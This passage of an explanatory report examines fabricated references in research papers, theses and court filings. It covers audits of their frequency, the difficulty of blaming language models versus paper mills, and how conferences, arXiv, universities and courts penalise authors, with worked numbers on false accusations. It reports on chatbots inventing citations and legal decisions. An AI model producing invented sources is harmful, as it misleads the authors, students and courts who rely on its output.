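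They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and report that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained. This figure is harder to interpret because some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and a journal has no reason to remove those. If the count included them, the figure overstates how often editors missed a fabricated reference.

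The counts also do not distinguish between a reference that supports a paper's main conclusion and one in a passing remark. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made this criticism of the Lancet audit to Retraction Watch, and called its findings the "tip of the iceberg" compared with real citations that are inaccurate or biased. Zhao and colleagues likewise think that citing real works for claims they do not make is a more common problem, and one that a title search cannot detect.

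### Who or what made a reference up

These audits can't establish who or what invented a particular reference. The Lancet team lists uncritical use of AI tools, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, as possible explanations. In one surgical journal, two authors were at the core of 11 papers from 2025 that contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. This looks like the work of a paper mill, but mills can use chatbots too, so the explanations overlap.

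Zhao and colleagues' subtraction can be applied roughly to the Lancet figures. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025, so the increase makes up 92 per cent of the later rate. But more paper mills would raise that rate just as more chatbot use would, and the Lancet team also mentions changes in which journals PubMed Central includes. Badalova and Mayr point out that neither of the two large audits proves that a language model produced any particular reference.

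Language models are still the best explanation for the overall rise. The researchers searched computing education papers from 2021 onwards, and all 30 confirmed cases date from 2025 and 2026. Most of them attach invented authors to a real title, and *Testing Our Foundations* cites experiments in which language models got authors wrong far more often than other details. But this evidence can't establish the cause of an individual case. An author may have misremembered a title or copied the reference in good faith from someone else's bibliography, and when a paper has several authors, the reference list does not record who added the entry.

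## Decisions that rest on a failed search

An audit reports a rate, so it can leave individual references unresolved, whereas an editor, judge or examiner has to decide about one particular author. Conferences, archives, universities and courts now punish people for citing works that nobody can find. These institutions differ in how much searching they require and in when the accused can respond.

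### Conferences, archives and publishers

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers already accepted for its 2026 conference. According to ACL's statement, an automated system flagged suspicious citations in the final versions, and senior members of the programme committee then reviewed every flag to confirm that the cited work did not exist. The rule applies whether a person or a language model invented the reference, so the chairs had to establish only that the work did not exist and could ignore who invented it, which audits cannot determine.

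ACL did not name its automated system, but David Jurgens, one of the four chairs who signed the statement, wrote HalRef, the tool that wrongly flagged most of the sound references in the test by Badalova and Mayr. Without human review, a program with that error rate would have condemned almost every paper.

ACL's statement does not mention any chance for authors to produce a disputed work before the rejection. ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans.

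Other conferences have similar rules. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. According to its website, GPTZero will check every reference in every 2026 submission to EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Senior committee members examine the flagged entries. A paper with any "unverifiable" reference may be rejected, and its authors may be barred from submitting in 2026 and 2027. Taken literally, "unverifiable" is much broader than ACL's "non-existent", because it would include a real article in an old railway magazine that no database lists.

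NeurIPS had no settled penalty for the 53 accepted papers in which an outside analysis found hallucinated references. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Statistical Modeling, 2026) quotes a statement from the NeurIPS board that the use of language models is "rapidly evolving" and concludes that the leadership was unsure what to do.

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint archive arXiv, posted a rule on X that penalizes authors for unchecked language model output (reprinted in FlowingData, 2026). If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check the output, arXiv bars them from submitting for a year. After that, it will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* lists hallucinated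 references among Dietterich's examples, along with leftover remarks from the chatbot.

Dietterich argues that an invented reference shows that nobody checked the text, and that readers can't trust anything in a paper with unchecked text. The first claim holds if the work really doesn't exist, but a failed search may not establish that. According to AI Directory, which relays an interview with the news site 404 Media, a moderator and a section chair must both confirm the problem, and authors can appeal. Tay notes that the rule appeared in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

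Publishers usually act after publication. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. The publisher said it no longer had confidence in the book, and a failed search can justify that without proof that any single work was invented. One missing reference could easily be a gap in a database, but 25 in one book are hard to explain that way. In Korea, a journal retracted a study of China's space industry after errors were found in 17 of about 40 references. The researcher was also banned from publishing in journals for three years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

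### Students whose sources existed

The best-documented wrong accusation was made at the University of Groningen, against a marketing student whose master's thesis listed several works that do not exist in its bibliography. He admitted the errors at once and said ChatGPT had introduced them when he asked it to reorganise the list. He also submitted a corrected list and an earlier version without the invented works. The examination board still ruled that he had committed fraud, annulled his work for the course and excluded him from it for a year, which also made him ineligible to graduate with distinction.

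The university's appeal board upheld the decision. According to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), the main text cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography, and the board concluded from this omission that ChatGPT must have invented them too.

The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, annulled the finding in the summer of 2026. OOG TV's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026) reports that eight of the eleven disputed references matched real works in the earlier bibliography. For each of the other three, the judge himself found a relevant academic source by the named author from the right year "after a simple search". The supervisor had once e-mailed the student one of the articles.

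The judge's search has limits as evidence because a reference in running text gives only a name and a year. That makes it much easier to match than a title, and a match doesn't prove that the student had that article in mind. But the university had to prove fraud, and a plausible match was enough to create doubt. Punt's *Rechter* (2024) reports that in an earlier plagiarism case the same court required proof beyond reasonable doubt and gave the student the benefit of any remaining doubt. The Groningen examiner must now mark the thesis and may lower the grade for carelessness.

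A law student at Tilburg University won a similar appeal over two references. One lacked an author and had a shortened title, and the other had the wrong title but the right author, year and journal. According to Omroep Brabant's *Tilburg University recht student vrijgesproken van scriptiefraude*, she supplied the correct details, and the university's appeal board ruled that the works existed and could be traced. It annulled the fraud finding and ordered the examination board to pay €1,332 in costs.

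Two other students lost such cases at the Council of State in the same summer. Earlier in 2026, the court had upheld a fraud finding against a law student at Inholland, a Dutch university of applied sciences, because more than half of the references in her research plan were faulty or non-existent. She had been caught twice before. Punt's *Raad van State* (2026) reports that the court upheld her exclusion from exams but did not let Inholland expel her, because the institution had reduced one penalty for her personal circumstances but ignored them when setting the other.

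In Dubai, the Court of Cassation ruled on 29 October 2026 against a master's student whose university had dismissed him. He argued that software for detecting AI-written text was unreliable. The court answered that other evidence was sufficient, because a court-appointed expert had checked the thesis and found that it cited judicial rulings that did not exist or were misrepresented. Gulf News' *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that he also lost his claim for compensation. In the Groningen case, a fresh search by the court cleared the student.

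A committee can dismiss a complaint about hallucinated references because the cited works exist or because it considers the errors less serious than misconduct, so a dismissal alone does not establish which references are real. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* reported in September 2026 that Sweden's national committee on research misconduct had dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. The complaint alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references. Dignum denied that any were fabricated and said she had made ordinary editing mistakes.

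### Courts and invented decisions

A court can test a citation by asking the lawyer for a copy. In a 2025 murder case in the Australian state of Victoria, the judge's staff could not find several decisions that the defence had cited, so they asked for copies. CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI* reports that the lawyers then admitted the decisions did not exist. The mistake delayed the case by a day.

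A court in Mississippi found fictitious citations in filings from both sides of a dispute over legal fees. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that the court ordered the lawyers to show why it should not punish them. This puts the burden on the lawyers, but only after the court has searched for the citations itself. At a hearing, two of the lawyers admitted that they had not checked the output of AI tools, and the other two admitted that they had signed filings without reading them. Futurism's *Furious Judge Cancels Entire Trial* reports fines of $1,000 to $3,500. The judge removed all four from the case, cancelled the trial and barred two of them from the district's court for two years.

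Penalties were higher in the autumn of 2026. In September, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In October, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

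Some of these rulings rest on refuted claims rather than a failed search. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven quotations that the cited decisions either did not contain or did not support. He refuted the quotations, since he could read the decisions. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the motion.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), which reports that ruling, also describes a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. By June 2026 it held about 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contained AI hallucinations, including 1,116 from the United States. The database is crowd-sourced, so the American total partly reflects who sends in cases. It also excludes cases in which a lawyer answered a judge's query by producing a real decision, so it can't show how often courts wrongly suspect citations.

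### Ratings for public statements

Fact-checking outlets face the same problem with claims by public figures. PolitiFact's published principles put the burden of proof on the speaker. Its reporters ask for the speaker's evidence and can rate a statement false if none turns up. Snopes has a rating called "Unproven" for claims that the evidence neither establishes nor definitively disproves. The two outlets could therefore find the same evidence and publish different verdicts.

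In Glockner and colleagues' sample, the two outlets seldom based a verdict only on a lack of evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that when sources disagree, established fact-checkers explain in writing why the claim misleads. A written explanation is also useful when there are no sources, because it shows readers whether "false" means the outlet found evidence against the claim or found nothing.

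PolitiFact's rule is fair to a senator, who chose to make the claim and has staff to supply the source. A generated biography has no such speaker, so the nearest equivalent is to ask the person who published it for the source.

### What each safeguard adds

| Who decides | What has to be established | Who checks the flag | When the writer can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | The cited work does not exist | Senior committee members | By resubmitting the paper |
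| arXiv | Clear evidence that authors did not check a model's output | A moderator and a section chair | On appeal |
| Dutch universities | Fraud, beyond reasonable doubt | Examiners, then an appeal board and a court | Before the decision and on appeal |
| Courts | The decision does not exist, or does not contain the quotation | The judge and staff | Before any penalty, by producing a copy |

The calculation below shows why the last column matters. Suppose that 3,000 of a million references from published papers are fabricated, and that no search ever finds a match for a fabricated one. The success rates of the checks are hypothetical.

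| Check | Real works still not found | Chance that an unfound work is fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| First database, which misses 2% of real works | 19,940 | 13% |
| Another database, which finds half of the rest | 9,970 | 23% |
| Human search, which finds nine in ten of the rest | 997 | 75% |
| Request to the author, who produces 19 in 20 of the rest | 50 | 98% |

The second database adds little because the databases are missing many of the same works. The human search provides most of the evidence, but one in four accusations based on it alone would still be wrong. If punishing an innocent author is nine times as bad as letting a fabricated reference through, a penalty is justified only when the probability of fabrication is above 90 per cent. In this example, the probability passes that threshold only after the request to the author.

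An author's answer needs checking too. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes an author who supplied a new list of 21 sources. The reporters could verify four of them, and she then sent another list of 25, all apparently real. A list of real works compiled afterwards does not show which sources the paper used. The Groningen student's bibliography was better evidence because it predated the accusation.

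### The price of a single reference

Known cases show that a wrongful finding can take away a year of study, and that an invented precedent can delay a murder case or end a client's lawsuit. They do not show how often either kind of mistake happens. Wrong accusations come to light mainly when someone appeals and wins, and a student who accepts a penalty for a badly formatted reference leaves no ruling. Invented references that nobody checks also go unnoticed.

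Even a very careful procedure will penalize some sound papers if one reference is enough for a penalty. Suppose that a conference accepts 2,000 papers with 50 references each, and that its software and reviewers together wrongly condemn 1 sound reference in 10,000. About ten sound papers would be rejected. If the rule required two condemned references in the same paper, and the mistakes were independent, the expected number would fall to about 0.02. In practice it would be higher, because an author who cites one poorly indexed magazine probably cites others. The two-reference rule would also let through every paper with a single fabricated reference, and most of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two.
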